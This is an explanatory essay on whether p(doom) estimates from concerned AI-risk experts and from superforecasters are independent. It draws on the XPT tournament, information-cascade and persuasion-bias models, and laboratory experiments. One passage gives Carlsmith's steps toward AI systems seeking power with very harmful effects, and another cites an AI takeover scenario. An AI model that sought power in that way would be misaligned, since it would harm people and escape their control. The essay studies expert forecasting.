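# Are AI-risk experts' extinction estimates independent? Shared deference among concerned experts and among superforecasters

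## The two sets of numbers and the charge of shared deference

People who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. This estimate is informally called p(doom). The term has no standard definition or deadline. Some people count only extinction, while others also count a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. The deadline may be 2070 or 2100, or there may be none. Two people who both say 10% may therefore believe different things.

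The best-known comparison of such numbers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the Forecasting Research Institute had subject experts and skilled generalist forecasters, known as superforecasters, argue about threats to humanity in 2022. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median answer was 3% among 29 AI experts, about eight times the 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither group much.

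Superforecasters are people who ranked at the top of past forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the XPT's designers, and his colleagues identified the first of them in the early 2010s, mostly by their forecasts on short-run geopolitical and economic questions. Superforecasters have a good record on those questions, but Hadshar says there is limited evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects such as AI or to events eighty years away.

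The other group, the concerned experts, are people who work on AI or AI risk and put substantial probability on AI-caused extinction or permanent human disempowerment. This group is narrower than "AI experts". The XPT's 3% is the median for all the tournament's AI experts, worried or not, and the worried ones often give far higher estimates. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario of a near-term AI takeover, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three.

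Much of the concerned view developed in two overlapping communities. The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose readers wanted to reason better about uncertain questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued there at length that a machine much smarter than people would probably kill them. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, adopted the concern soon after, and its donors paid for much of the early research. People in these communities read the same essays, worked for the same few organisations and often knew each other.

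That history suggests a social explanation of the gap. If the concerned experts adjust their estimates toward each other's, many of those estimates may rest on evidence from only a few people. A reader impressed by how many informed people are worried would then be counting the same evidence several times.

### Independent impressions and deference

Suppose Ana has read the main arguments and, going by them alone, would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%. Several people she knows have spent years on the subject and put it at about 30%. She thinks their judgment is at least as good as hers, so she settles on 15%. Her independent impression, which is what she would believe from the arguments and evidence if she ignored what others believe, is 5%. Her all-things-considered belief, which also gives weight to their views, is 15%. The ten-point difference comes from deference, which means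 moving one's belief towards another person's because of who holds it rather than the reasons they give.

The vocabulary comes from the communities themselves. The entry *Independent impression* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, traces the idea to a comment on Overcoming Bias by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in everyone else's. *Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021) explains that such an impression may use other people's reasons, so far as one knows them, but not the bare fact that they hold the view. MichaelA gives a non-numerical example. His independent impression is that an inescapable dystopia is plausibly more likely than extinction. Few people who have thought hard about such risks seem to agree, so he moves some way towards their view and lets the adjusted belief guide his research and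 career.

The EA Forum commenter aaron_mai pointed out that "deference" in formal epistemology can mean adopting another person's probability outright, whereas people in EA usually mean something looser, such as taking that probability as significant evidence. Ana defers only in the looser sense, which is the one that matters here.

Ana did nothing wrong. Most people form most of their beliefs this way. But a problem arises when Ben, who is also trying to make up his mind, talks to the same specialists and then to Ana. He hears 30% several times and then 15%, and counts Ana as one more informed person who finds the risk serious. Ana's own reading of the arguments had led her to 5%, so Ben mistakes evidence against the specialists' view for mild support. MichaelA advises people to track the two beliefs separately and to make clear which one they are sharing, partly to avoid information cascades,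 in which people follow earlier opinions and their own evidence is lost. Two readers of his post doubted that anyone can keep the two beliefs separate for long. If they are right, even a survey that asks for independent impressions will collect answers that partly reflect other people's views.

### Three strengths of the charge

The charge is that the probabilities concerned experts report are largely all-things-considered beliefs resting on the work of a few people, and that listeners, including other experts, treat each one as an independent impression. Sam Clarke made this charge from inside the community in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). Writing about timelines, which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, he suspected that "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people", and he thought discussions of p(doom) could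 suffer from the same lack of clarity about deference. The charge has a weak, a moderate and a strong version, which need different evidence and would undermine the experts' estimates to different degrees.

The crudest version of the charge is that people copy someone else's number. Clarke gives an example of how a person might acknowledge doing so: "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines". Ajeya Cotra is a researcher who wrote a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. If fifty people defer to her in this way, a survey of them and Cotra would collect fifty-one answers but only one independent estimate. If respondents are copying, their figures should cluster around a well-known person's figure, and they should be unable to explain how they reached them.

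In a subtler version, people copy a framework, which then yields similar numbers. Cotra's "bio anchors" method, for example, estimates how much computing power advanced AI would need by comparison with biological systems. In another of Clarke's model sentences, the speaker put their own inputs into this method and got a date after half an hour's thought. That speaker has done some work, but it is unclear how much.

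An example with probabilities makes the problem easier to see. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose figures Hadshar lists, broke the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into four steps. He gave 65% to its becoming feasible to build AI systems of a certain advanced kind, 80% to strong incentives to build and deploy them, and 40% to its being much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways. To the last step, that some of them would then seek power with very harmful effects (on the scale of a trillion dollars of damage), he gave 65%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they multiply:

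0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Suppose a second person uses the same four steps and, without looking at Carlsmith's probabilities, assigns 70%, 80%, 50% and 60%. The product is about 17%. These four judgments are new, but both estimates share any errors in the list of steps, and averaging them doesn't remove those errors. Both will be too high if the list omits a step at which the catastrophe could fail to happen, and too low if catastrophe could also happen in other ways.

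Hearing the same case from the same speaker has a similar effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both before and after the event, 89 attendees estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes on unimpeded. The attendees did not each investigate the question before answering the second time, but they did more than repeat what they had heard, since the event included a two-sided conversation and a listener who finds an argument sound has at least judged it. Still, an audience's agreement is mainly evidence that an argument is persuasive, which is much weaker than evidence that its premises are true, and some attendees may well have been convinced before they arrived.

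People can find it hard to tell whether they are judging a claim for themselves or deferring to someone else. Emrik, a commenter on Clarke's post, gave the example of someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for certain technical reasons. The listener believes they are weighing the reasons but is only using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke replied that he had often done this himself.

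In the remaining version of the charge, people may arrive at a lower number on their own but keep it to themselves because they fear the consequences of voicing it. This would mislead observers even if nobody's private belief changed, because the low figures would stay hidden. The evidence for this is thin. In the discussion under *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, a commenter wrote that on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend, it is "hard to do independent thinking without feeling like a fool". The discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* contains a more specific worry. The man who ran the survey works at MIRI and puts a high probability on AI risk. He suggested that respondents who knew this might have leaned towards the answer he would like, or might have anchored on a forum discussion they had been following. A commenter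 repeated the suggestion but would not have expected it to have so large an effect. These are individual remarks rather than measurements, but they show what an anonymous survey would have to guard against.

Selection also produces agreement and is easy to confuse with deference. Emrik gives the example of philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. This difference may not come from deference, because people who already believe in God are more likely to take up the subject, just as people who already fear AI are more likely to work on it. Members of a field could therefore form their views independently and still give a skewed picture of what informed people would conclude.

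### Who makes the charge, and against whom

Another insider, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, has also raised the matter. He complained of an echo chamber in a 2026 survey of people the organisers called leaders in the field, arguing that the invitations already favoured one cluster of opinion.

The closest outside version of the charge is a remark by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted it with the comment that the blogger's own view was not far from it. Pinker wrote that the people who discuss AI as an existential threat share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and EA communities, which is to start from a couple of assumptions and pile one dubious step on another. His complaint is about a shared framework, and he mentions social ties only in the parenthesis.

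Pinker's November 2026 essay opens with a different objection, that the AI 2027 scenario and Alexander's odds are far-fetched. In the same dispute he dismissed such probabilities as "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026). This is an objection to false precision, and it does not establish deference, because someone can arrive at a mood independently or take a carefully computed figure from someone else.

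Nearly the same charge applies to the superforecasters. They have trained on the same methods, worked in teams and compared forecasts for years. A superforecaster with no settled view on AI could copy the group's median. The group could share a framework that starts from how often comparable events have happened, and for human extinction that frequency is zero. And a member who said 20% might expect colleagues to see it as a beginner's mistake.

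Hadshar raises a version of this when discussing how well the two groups predicted other participants' forecasts. The XPT rewarded participants for these predictions because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today. Superforecasters did better than experts, but their lead came from predicting each other, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar acknowledges that the lead may reflect "a relatively small social group" whose members had talked a great deal, rather than greater accuracy in general. The same summary also lists a reason to trust superforecasters, which is that they may be less prone to groupthink than domain experts. We can't tell from the scores alone which remark is closer to the truth.

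### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Suppose someone proved the crudest form of the charge against the concerned experts, that forty people say 10% and all of them took the figure from one analyst. Very little would follow directly about the risk, because people can be right without having reached their views independently. Schoolchildren, for example, learn the correct age of the Earth from a handful of textbooks. The forty reports would amount to a single estimate of 10%, as good or as bad as the analyst's reasoning.

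A belief's origin counts against it if the same process would have produced that belief whatever the facts were. Someone who learns that a coin toss decided their view has a reason to give it up. A community that gave jobs and standing only to people with high extinction estimates would be partly in that position. A community whose newcomers defer to whoever has thought hardest about the question is better off, because if that person found a mistake, and the others were still paying attention to their views, the shared estimate would change.

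So far, neither group has the better track record that would make much of this argument unnecessary. The Forecasting Research Institute compared them on 38 XPT questions that resolved by mid-2025, and its report on near-term accuracy in the tournament found that superforecasters and experts were similarly accurate overall and that both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. Someone deciding whom to believe about 2100 therefore has to look at the arguments and at how many separate judgments each median reflects.

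If a group's estimates aren't independent, their agreement is weaker evidence for the number they agree on, but that doesn't show the number is wrong. A reader who decides that the concerned experts amount to a few voices has less reason to trust their figure, but no new reason to adopt the superforecasters' 0.38% instead. Likewise, if all 88 superforecasters relied on the same argument from past frequencies, they should count as one vote rather than 88, but the argument would be as strong as before.

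## Models of how a group can agree without independent evidence

A group of sensible people can come to agree on something using the evidence of only one or two of them. Economists have modelled several ways this can happen, mostly for restaurants, fashions and voters rather than AI. The people in these models are much simpler than real ones, but the models show how little evidence a large majority can be based on.

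### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently showed how a person can be right to ignore her own evidence.

Suppose people decide one at a time whether to sign a public statement that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. At the start, each thinks the statement is as likely to be true as false. Each then studies the question privately and forms a tentative view, which has a 70% chance of being right. They can see who has already signed or declined, but not anyone else's reasoning.

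Dana goes first and has only her own leaning to go on, so she follows it. Eli can therefore tell from her choice which way she leaned. If she signed and he also leans towards signing, he signs too. If she signed and he leans against it, the two leanings cancel out because they are equally reliable, which leaves him at even odds. In this version of the model, he then tosses a coin.

Suppose Dana and Eli have both signed, and Farah, who is third, leans against signing. Dana must have leaned in favour. Eli probably did too, although he may have leaned against and let the coin decide. Together their signatures outweigh Farah's own leaning, and by Bayes' rule she should think the statement about 57% likely to be true, so she signs. But she would also have signed if she had leaned in favour, so her signature gives the fourth person no information. The fourth person and everyone after are in the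 same position as Farah. They are all in an information cascade, where the rational choice no longer depends on one's own evidence.

The cascade can easily be wrong. Suppose the statement is in fact false. Dana wrongly signs with probability 0.3. Eli then signs if he also leans the wrong way (0.3), or if he leans the right way and the coin tells him to sign (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35). The chance that both sign is

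0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195

By the same reasoning, the chance that both correctly decline is 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases, Dana and Eli choose differently, so their choices cancel out and Farah is in the same position Dana was. A cascade eventually forms, and the chance that it is the wrong one is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%.

One person deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and a queue of a thousand does only slightly better. If eleven equally accurate people decided without watching each other, their majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Some of the difference arises because undecided people in the queue flip a coin. If they followed their own leaning instead, wrong cascades would form about 16% of the time, still twice the error rate of the eleven-person majority.

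Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun is about 4% after four people and less than 0.1% after ten.

Banerjee's best-known example is more extreme. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and everyone knows beforehand that A is slightly more likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A happens to choose first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so she goes by the slight initial advantage and chooses A. Her choice is sensible for her but reveals nothing about her own information, so the third person faces the same decision, and all hundred end up at A. If she had followed her own information, the third person would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm her choice does to the people behind her a herd externality.

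A respected first speaker can make a group less accurate. Bikhchandani and his co-authors show that if the person with the most accurate information goes first, everyone else follows, even if the difference in accuracy is tiny. Suppose Dana's leaning is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. When Eli's leaning differs from Dana's, hers is slightly more likely to be right, so he copies her, and so does everyone else. The whole group is therefore wrong 29% of the time. The later people would be better off if Dana were slightly less accurate than they are, because Eli would then act on his own evidence and the others could learn from it.

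### How fragile a cascade is

People in a cascade have no reason to be very confident. A bystander who has no evidence of her own, but understands how a thousand signatures came about, should think the statement is about 75% likely to be true, the same as after the first two signatures. Eyster and Rabin (2010) point out more generally that fully rational people cannot often be both confident and wrong. If a herd settles on the wrong answer 40% of the time, its members cannot on average be more than 60% confident. A community whose members were nearly certain of something false would therefore need a different explanation.

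This lack of confidence also makes cascades fragile. In the 1992 model, a single piece of public evidence slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can be enough to break a cascade, however many people have joined it. The next person goes back to using her own evidence, and the people behind her can learn from what she does. Bikhchandani and his co-authors calculated that when private evidence is right 75% of the time and there is no public evidence, the thousandth person in the queue has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. An average of ten public releases over the whole queue raises that chance to 98%.

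If concern about AI were a cascade in this strict sense, one good piece of contrary public evidence should lead many people to think for themselves again. If agreement survives such evidence, something else must sustain it, such as better evidence, social pressure or people's failure to notice that they are in a cascade.

Cascades depend on people's evidence staying private. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), learning stops after a few choices when later people see only what earlier people chose. When they also see the private information behind each choice, the shared evidence keeps growing and the group eventually settles on the right answer. People still end up agreeing, but their agreement reflects everyone's evidence. A group that publishes its reasoning is closer to this second case than one that publishes only its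 conclusions.

### When people state probabilities

A person who gives a p(doom) reveals more than one who only signs or declines to sign. Take Dana, Eli and Farah again, and suppose Dana leans in favour while the other two lean against. If they can only sign or decline, all three may sign. Dana signs because she leans in favour, Eli because of a coin flip, and Farah because the first two signed. If they state probabilities instead, Dana says 70%. Eli, whose evidence cancels hers, says 50%. Farah can see from the drop that Eli's evidence was unfavourable, adds her own, and says 30%. The group has now used all three pieces of evidence and reached a different conclusion.

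Bikhchandani and his co-authors cite the economist In Ho Lee's result that people's behaviour generally converges on the correct action when they can choose from a continuous range. Eyster and Rabin explain that this happens because an action that closely reflects a person's belief reveals each new bit of information. People still herd in Banerjee's formal model, which also has a continuous range, because only the exactly correct option brings any reward and so nobody gains by compromising between two candidates.

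A strict cascade is therefore a poor model of p(doom) estimates, because someone with contrary evidence can say 8% where the last person said 10%. The model fits better if people round to figures such as 1%, 10% or 50%. Someone whose evidence would move her from 10% to 8% then still says 10%, so her answer doesn't reflect her evidence, much as with Farah. Summaries can have the same effect, as when a reporter counts how many researchers are "worried".

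The model fits yes-or-no decisions better than it fits probability estimates. Such decisions include whether to make a career of AI risk, fund an organisation or sign an open letter, and other people can see them more easily than the doubts behind them. Banerjee mentions academics who choose to work on a topic because it is "hot". A field could grow through a cascade even if its members then gave honest and quite varied probabilities.

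Stated probabilities also work this well in the example only because Farah knows that Eli had already heard Dana. Someone who didn't know this would mistake Dana's 70% and Eli's 50% for two separate readings of the evidence.

### Counting one argument several times

That mistake is double counting, which means treating several reports from one source as separate evidence. Its effect is easiest to calculate with odds and a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. To update on the evidence, one multiplies the claim's odds by that ratio.

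Suppose Ben starts with a 1% probability of AI-caused extinction, or odds of 1 to 99. He then hears an argument that he judges to have a likelihood ratio of 5, so his odds become 5 to 99, or about 5%. A week later he hears the same argument from a colleague, and then again on a podcast. If he treats each hearing as new evidence, his odds rise to 25 to 99 (about 20%) and then to 125 to 99 (about 56%), even though all he has learned since the first hearing is that the argument is popular.

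Double counting can just as easily push an estimate down. A superforecaster might start at 10% and hear a good sceptical argument that divides the odds by five. If she counts it once, her estimate falls to about 2%. If three teammates repeat it and she counts it three times, her estimate falls below 0.1%. Double counting could have affected both the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% and a concerned expert's 30%, but the figures alone are not enough to tell whether it did.

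Hearing the argument again can make Ben surer that it works, if he didn't follow it properly the first time or if the colleague has looked for flaws in it and found none. But if the right ratio for the argument is 5 when it is entirely sound, no number of people vouching for it should take him above 5%. To go higher, he needs a different argument or new facts.

Eyster and Rabin studied what happens when everyone in a sequence makes this mistake. Each person in their model receives some private evidence, sees all earlier beliefs, and then states a belief that others can read exactly. Fully rational people in this position converge on the truth, as with Dana, Eli and Farah's probabilities. The people in the model are a little less careful. They treat each earlier belief as if it reflected only that person's private evidence, forgetting that earlier people were also influenced by those before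 them.

The second person correctly combines her evidence with the first person's. The third hears both of them and so counts the first person's evidence twice, once directly and once as part of what the second person believes. The fourth counts it four times, and the number doubles with each further person, so the tenth counts the first person's evidence 256 times and her own once. If the first few people happen to have misleading evidence, it may outweigh everything the later ones find. In simulations of Eyster and Rabin's main example, the group became completely confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time.

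This differs from a rational cascade, in which a careful observer who sees a hundred people go to the same restaurant one after another infers about two pieces of evidence in its favour. An observer who makes Eyster and Rabin's mistake infers a hundred, and becomes more certain with every new diner. People who double count can therefore end up both wrong and very sure of themselves, even if they state probabilities. In one version, three people take turns indefinitely and receive fresh private evidence each time. Any of them would eventually find the truth alone, but by listening to each other they may settle on a falsehood.

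Correcting for the overlap is harder than it sounds, as a small example shows. Suppose everyone starts at 50%. Dana then says 70%. Eli and Farah each talk to Dana but not to each other, and both also say 70%. If they reason well, their own evidence favoured neither side, and Gil, who hears all three, should say 70%. If he treated the three figures as independent, he would say 93%. Now suppose Dana had said 50%, while Eli and Farah still said 70%. Each of them must have found evidence in favour, so Gil should go up to about 84%. Given what Eli and Farah say, a higher figure from Dana should lower Gil's estimate.

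Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that when earlier people have imitated each other, a rational observer should imitate the group only to a limited extent and should often move in the opposite direction from some of its members. They think it unrealistic to expect people to discount the repetition fully, and hardly anyone reasons this way in ordinary life. To discount repetition in p(doom) estimates, a reader would need to know whose work each person had read before settling on a figure, and few people who state a figure include that information.

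### Repeated averaging around a hub

In the models so far, each person speaks once or a few times in a fixed order, but members of a real community talk to each other for years. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of this repeated discussion. Everyone starts with an opinion, such as a probability. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to, using the same weights every time.

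Take five people. One is a hub, a well-known researcher who thinks extinction 30% likely. The other four are followers, who each start at 2%. The hub gives a weight of 0.8 to her own opinion and 0.05 to each follower's. Each follower gives half the weight to his own opinion and half to the hub's. In the first round the hub moves to

0.8 × 30% + 4 × 0.05 × 2% = 24.4%

and each follower moves to

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

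They then repeat the process with the new figures.

| Round | Hub | Each follower |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 2% |
| 1 | 24.4% | 16% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 21.5% |
| In the long run | 22% | 22% |

The plain average of the five starting opinions is 7.6%. After three rounds, a survey would find all five people giving estimates between 21% and 23%, which looks like strong agreement, though four of them started at 2%.

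The final figure depends on how much weight people give to others and receive from them. The hub gives a total of 0.2 to her followers, while each follower gives 0.5 to her. If *h* is the hub's share of influence over the final opinion and *f* is the followers' combined share, then 0.2*h* = 0.5*f*. That makes *h* 5/7 and *f* 2/7, and the consensus is 5/7 × 30% + 2/7 × 2% = 22%. The same weights can also pull the consensus down. If the hub had started at 2% and the followers at 30%, the consensus would have been 10%, against a plain average of 24.4%.

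Averaging once with people one trusts can be a reasonable way to use their evidence, but repeating it counts the same evidence again. In the second round, the hub's opinion already contains her followers' starting opinions and theirs already contain hers, yet everyone treats these mixed opinions as new evidence. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls the failure to allow for such repetition persuasion bias, and shows that it makes a person's influence depend on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

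Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analysed a network of this shape and found that adding followers does not change the hub's influence, as long as the total weight she gives them stays the same. With 400 followers instead of four, all starting at 2%, the group would still converge on 22%, although the plain average of all 401 starting opinions would be only just above 2%.

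Followers need not trust the hub very much for her to have this much influence. Suppose each gives her a weight of only 0.05, and she gives all of them together 0.02. Her share of the influence is still 5/7, because it depends on the ratio between the two weights. But agreement takes much longer. The gap between hub and followers shrinks by 7% each round, compared with 70% in the original example, so about half of it remains after ten rounds.

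Influence can also travel indirectly. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people in which each listens mainly to the person in front and slightly to the person behind. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the person at the front gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8, she has about three-quarters of the influence over the whole line, although only one other person listens to her directly. Someone could therefore hold a version of a famous researcher's estimate without having read or met that researcher.

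Golub and Jackson's main result is that even with this crude method, a large group will converge on the truth if its members start with independent and unbiased opinions and the most influential person's share of the influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Several communities with different leaders can do well if they are sufficiently connected. Small groups that receive far more attention than they give prevent the whole group from converging on the truth. Golub and Jackson make an exception for leaders whose information is much better than everyone else's, which matters for AI risk. If the hub at 30% has spent ten years on the question and the followers at 2% have spent an afternoon each, 22% may well be a better estimate than 7.6%. The consensus would still mostly be one person's opinion, so counting it as five independent opinions would be a mistake.

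The model is a rigid description of people. Nobody in it finds new evidence, loses interest in the subject or decides that the hub is unreliable. Most people also keep giving weight to their own initial opinion, which would keep the five from agreeing completely. Simple averaging also wouldn't predict the result of the XPT, where the experts' and superforecasters' medians were still far apart after four months of discussion. The model can fit this result only if people gave very little weight to the other group's opinions. Golub and Jackson do find that insular groups converge slowly with the rest of a society, even when their own members agree quickly.

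DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel also conclude that, under persuasion bias, people's opinions on many separate issues come to line up along a single left-right spectrum. This could be checked among people who discuss AI. If it holds, someone's view of how soon advanced AI will arrive would increasingly predict their view of how hard it is to control, and even their views on questions logically unrelated to either. Some of these views belong together for good reasons, so only correlations between unrelated views would be much evidence of persuasion bias.

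### Telling influence apart from other causes of agreement

If forty people who know each other all give high extinction estimates, it does not follow that any of these models applies. They may all have read the same good evidence, become acquainted because they already agreed, or influenced each other.

Selection alone can produce a large majority. Suppose 1,000 people think about AI risk without talking to anyone, and 100 of them conclude that it is high. Half of those 100 join a community that works on the problem, and so do 1% of the other 900. The community then has 59 members, of whom 50, or 85%, think the risk is high. All 50 reached that view independently, but a survey of the members would greatly overstate how common it was among the original 1,000, of whom only 10% held it.

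A group's average opinion and its members' opinions move together whether the members follow the group or the average simply records what they think, so an observer can't tell which is happening from the fact that they move together. The economist Charles Manski described this in 1993 as the reflection problem. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about mirrors can't tell from watching a person and their reflection which one causes the other's movements. Members' opinions may also move together because the members were alike to begin with or are responding to the same circumstances.

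In 2011 the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that observing a network of friends is generally not enough to distinguish influence from people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, unless one makes strong assumptions. Traits that nobody has recorded can affect both who becomes friends and what they believe. Suppose Ana raises her estimate in March and her friend Ben raises his in June. Ben may have followed her. But perhaps both are anxious people who became friends partly for that reason, and both reacted to the same alarming news, which Ana happened to read first.

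Even if Ana influenced Ben, he may not have deferred to her. His estimate would follow hers in the same way if she had given him an argument and he had judged it for himself.

Still, the explanations lead one to expect different things, and several imperfect signs pointing the same way are worth more than one.

| | Shared evidence | Like-minded people joining | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates | Fairly wide, since people weigh the same evidence differently | Dissenters are scarce, but the remaining estimates can vary a lot | Narrows with time and clusters near prominent people's figures |
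| Timing | Estimates move when evidence appears, including among people who don't know each other | Estimates were already high before people joined | Estimates move after people join, or after a prominent person announces a figure |
| Outsiders | Move to similar estimates once they have studied the same evidence | Those who study it for unrelated reasons give lower estimates | Those who study it without knowing whose view is whose give different estimates |
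| Reaction to debate | People move when they hear reasons or facts that are new to them | People move little, because they have usually heard the arguments | People move towards those they respect, even without new reasons, and ignore others |

Spread is the easiest of these to measure, but a narrow spread doesn't prove copying, because people who use the same four-step calculation may produce similar estimates without looking at each other's. A wide spread is fairly good evidence against plain copying. It is weaker evidence against deference in general, because a group may defer to several people who disagree, or its members may give the same hub very different weights.

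The most useful evidence on timing would be a record of what people thought before they joined the field. A researcher who put the probability of extinction at 20% before meeting anyone in the field did not get that figure from talking to her future colleagues, although she could have taken it from their essays. Changes after a public announcement are harder to interpret because prominent people usually publish their reasons along with a number, and the reasons may be what persuaded others. If someone announced a new figure without giving reasons and other people's estimates then moved towards it, those people would almost certainly be deferring.

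The best comparison is with outsiders who know the arguments and have no ties to the group, but such people are rare. Most people who know the arguments about AI risk in detail learned them from somebody who believed them, and many who stayed away did so because they found the arguments weak. An outsider may also give a low estimate only because she hasn't spent long on the question.

Debate is useful because an organiser can decide what people hear and when. Suppose participants first answer alone, then see only other people's numbers, and then read the reasons. Changes in their estimates at the second stage come from the numbers, and any further changes at the third come mostly from the reasons. An unchanged estimate is harder to interpret, because a participant will keep her estimate if she has already heard all the arguments, but also if her real reason for it is that everyone she trusts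 shares it.

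## Experiments on people who see each other's judgments

In a laboratory, researchers can decide what each participant knows and whose judgments they see, so they can work out what a careful person would conclude and compare it with what participants do. The tasks have little to do with AI. Participants guess which urn a ball came from, add up coin flips or estimate the calories in a meal.

### Following others too little

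Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether real people form information cascades. They used two urns, each with a different colour making up two-thirds of its balls. The experimenters secretly chose an urn, and each participant privately saw one ball from it. Participants then announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right.

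As in the example with Dana, Eli and Farah, the third person should ignore her own ball if the first two both named the other urn. Cascades did form in most of the rounds where the early announcements made them rational.

But people join cascades less readily than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind and looked at situations where participants would have earned more on average by going against their own ball. They did so only 44% of the time. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) thought this too harsh, because Weizsäcker had estimated the balls' reliability from the recorded results, although participants knew the true odds. Using the true odds and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they got 60%. When participants would have earned more on average by following their own ball, they did so 92%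 of the time.

People lean towards their own evidence on either figure. In Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' analysis, half of the participants went against their own ball only once the alternative was about 61% likely to be right, when anything above 50% should have been enough. Participants still earned 87% of the possible amount in situations where they should have followed others, so their mistakes lost them little money.

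This is some evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that people simply copy a number. If concerned experts or superforecasters behave like these participants, many of those whose own reading leads them to disagree with the majority will say so, and a large majority's agreement will reflect more independent evidence than the cascade model implies. However, the participants usually knew that their ball was as informative as anyone else's. A newcomer to AI risk may believe that the specialists' evidence is much better than hers, so she would probably follow others more readily than the participants did.

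People also overestimate how much evidence a cascade provides. In the model, if a cascade has begun by the tenth signature on a statement, the next ninety add no information. *Fragility of information cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants also stated how likely they thought each answer was. The more people they saw join a cascade, the more strongly they believed its answer. A long list of worried researchers, or of unworried forecasters, may therefore persuade people more than it should, even if they understand that some of those listed were following others.

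### Counting the same evidence more than once

In the urn experiments people see only choices. Estimates of p(doom) are numbers, and many already contain somebody else's number, as Ana's 15% did.

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people can handle estimates that mix shared and separate information in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown quantity with the help of separate, noisy estimates from four computers. Some participants saw the four estimates directly. Others saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with that of one other computer.

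Suppose A's estimate is 40 and the others' are 10, 20 and 10. The average of the four is 20. The second group of participants would see 40, 25, 30 and 25, which average 30, because each of the other three estimates has been averaged with A's. They could correct for this by, for example, doubling 25 and subtracting 40 to get the original 10. Many participants nevertheless treated the four figures as if they were separate. Most could do the arithmetic, and they did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the underlying estimates.

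That last result is encouraging because it suggests that people can discount a shared source once they notice it. But the participants knew exactly how each average was made, information that readers of p(doom) estimates rarely have.

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, studied what happens when this error passes from one person to the next. Each participant privately learned the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 coin flips. After seeing all the answers from earlier rounds, they stated the sum of their own result and the results of everyone who had gone in those rounds. The 168 participants, all students at University College London, earned more the closer their answers were to the correct sum.

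In half of the sessions, people answered one at a time. The right method in this case is to add one's own result to the last person's answer, which already includes all earlier results, and 75% of answers followed it. Most of the remaining answers gave earlier results too much weight, but this did little harm. Participants earned 76% of the maximum, compared with the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

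In the other sessions, four people answered at once in each of six rounds. Suppose the first four each have a result of +2 and everyone afterwards has 0. The correct total is 8 from the second round onwards, and all four people in that round answer 8. Someone in the third round now sees four answers of 2 and four of 8. If she adds them all up, she says 40, because she counts the first four results five times. To get the right answer she has to add up the second round's answers and subtract three times the first round's:

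32 − 3 × 8 = 8

If everyone in every round added up all the earlier answers, they would say 200 in the fourth round and 5,000 in the sixth.

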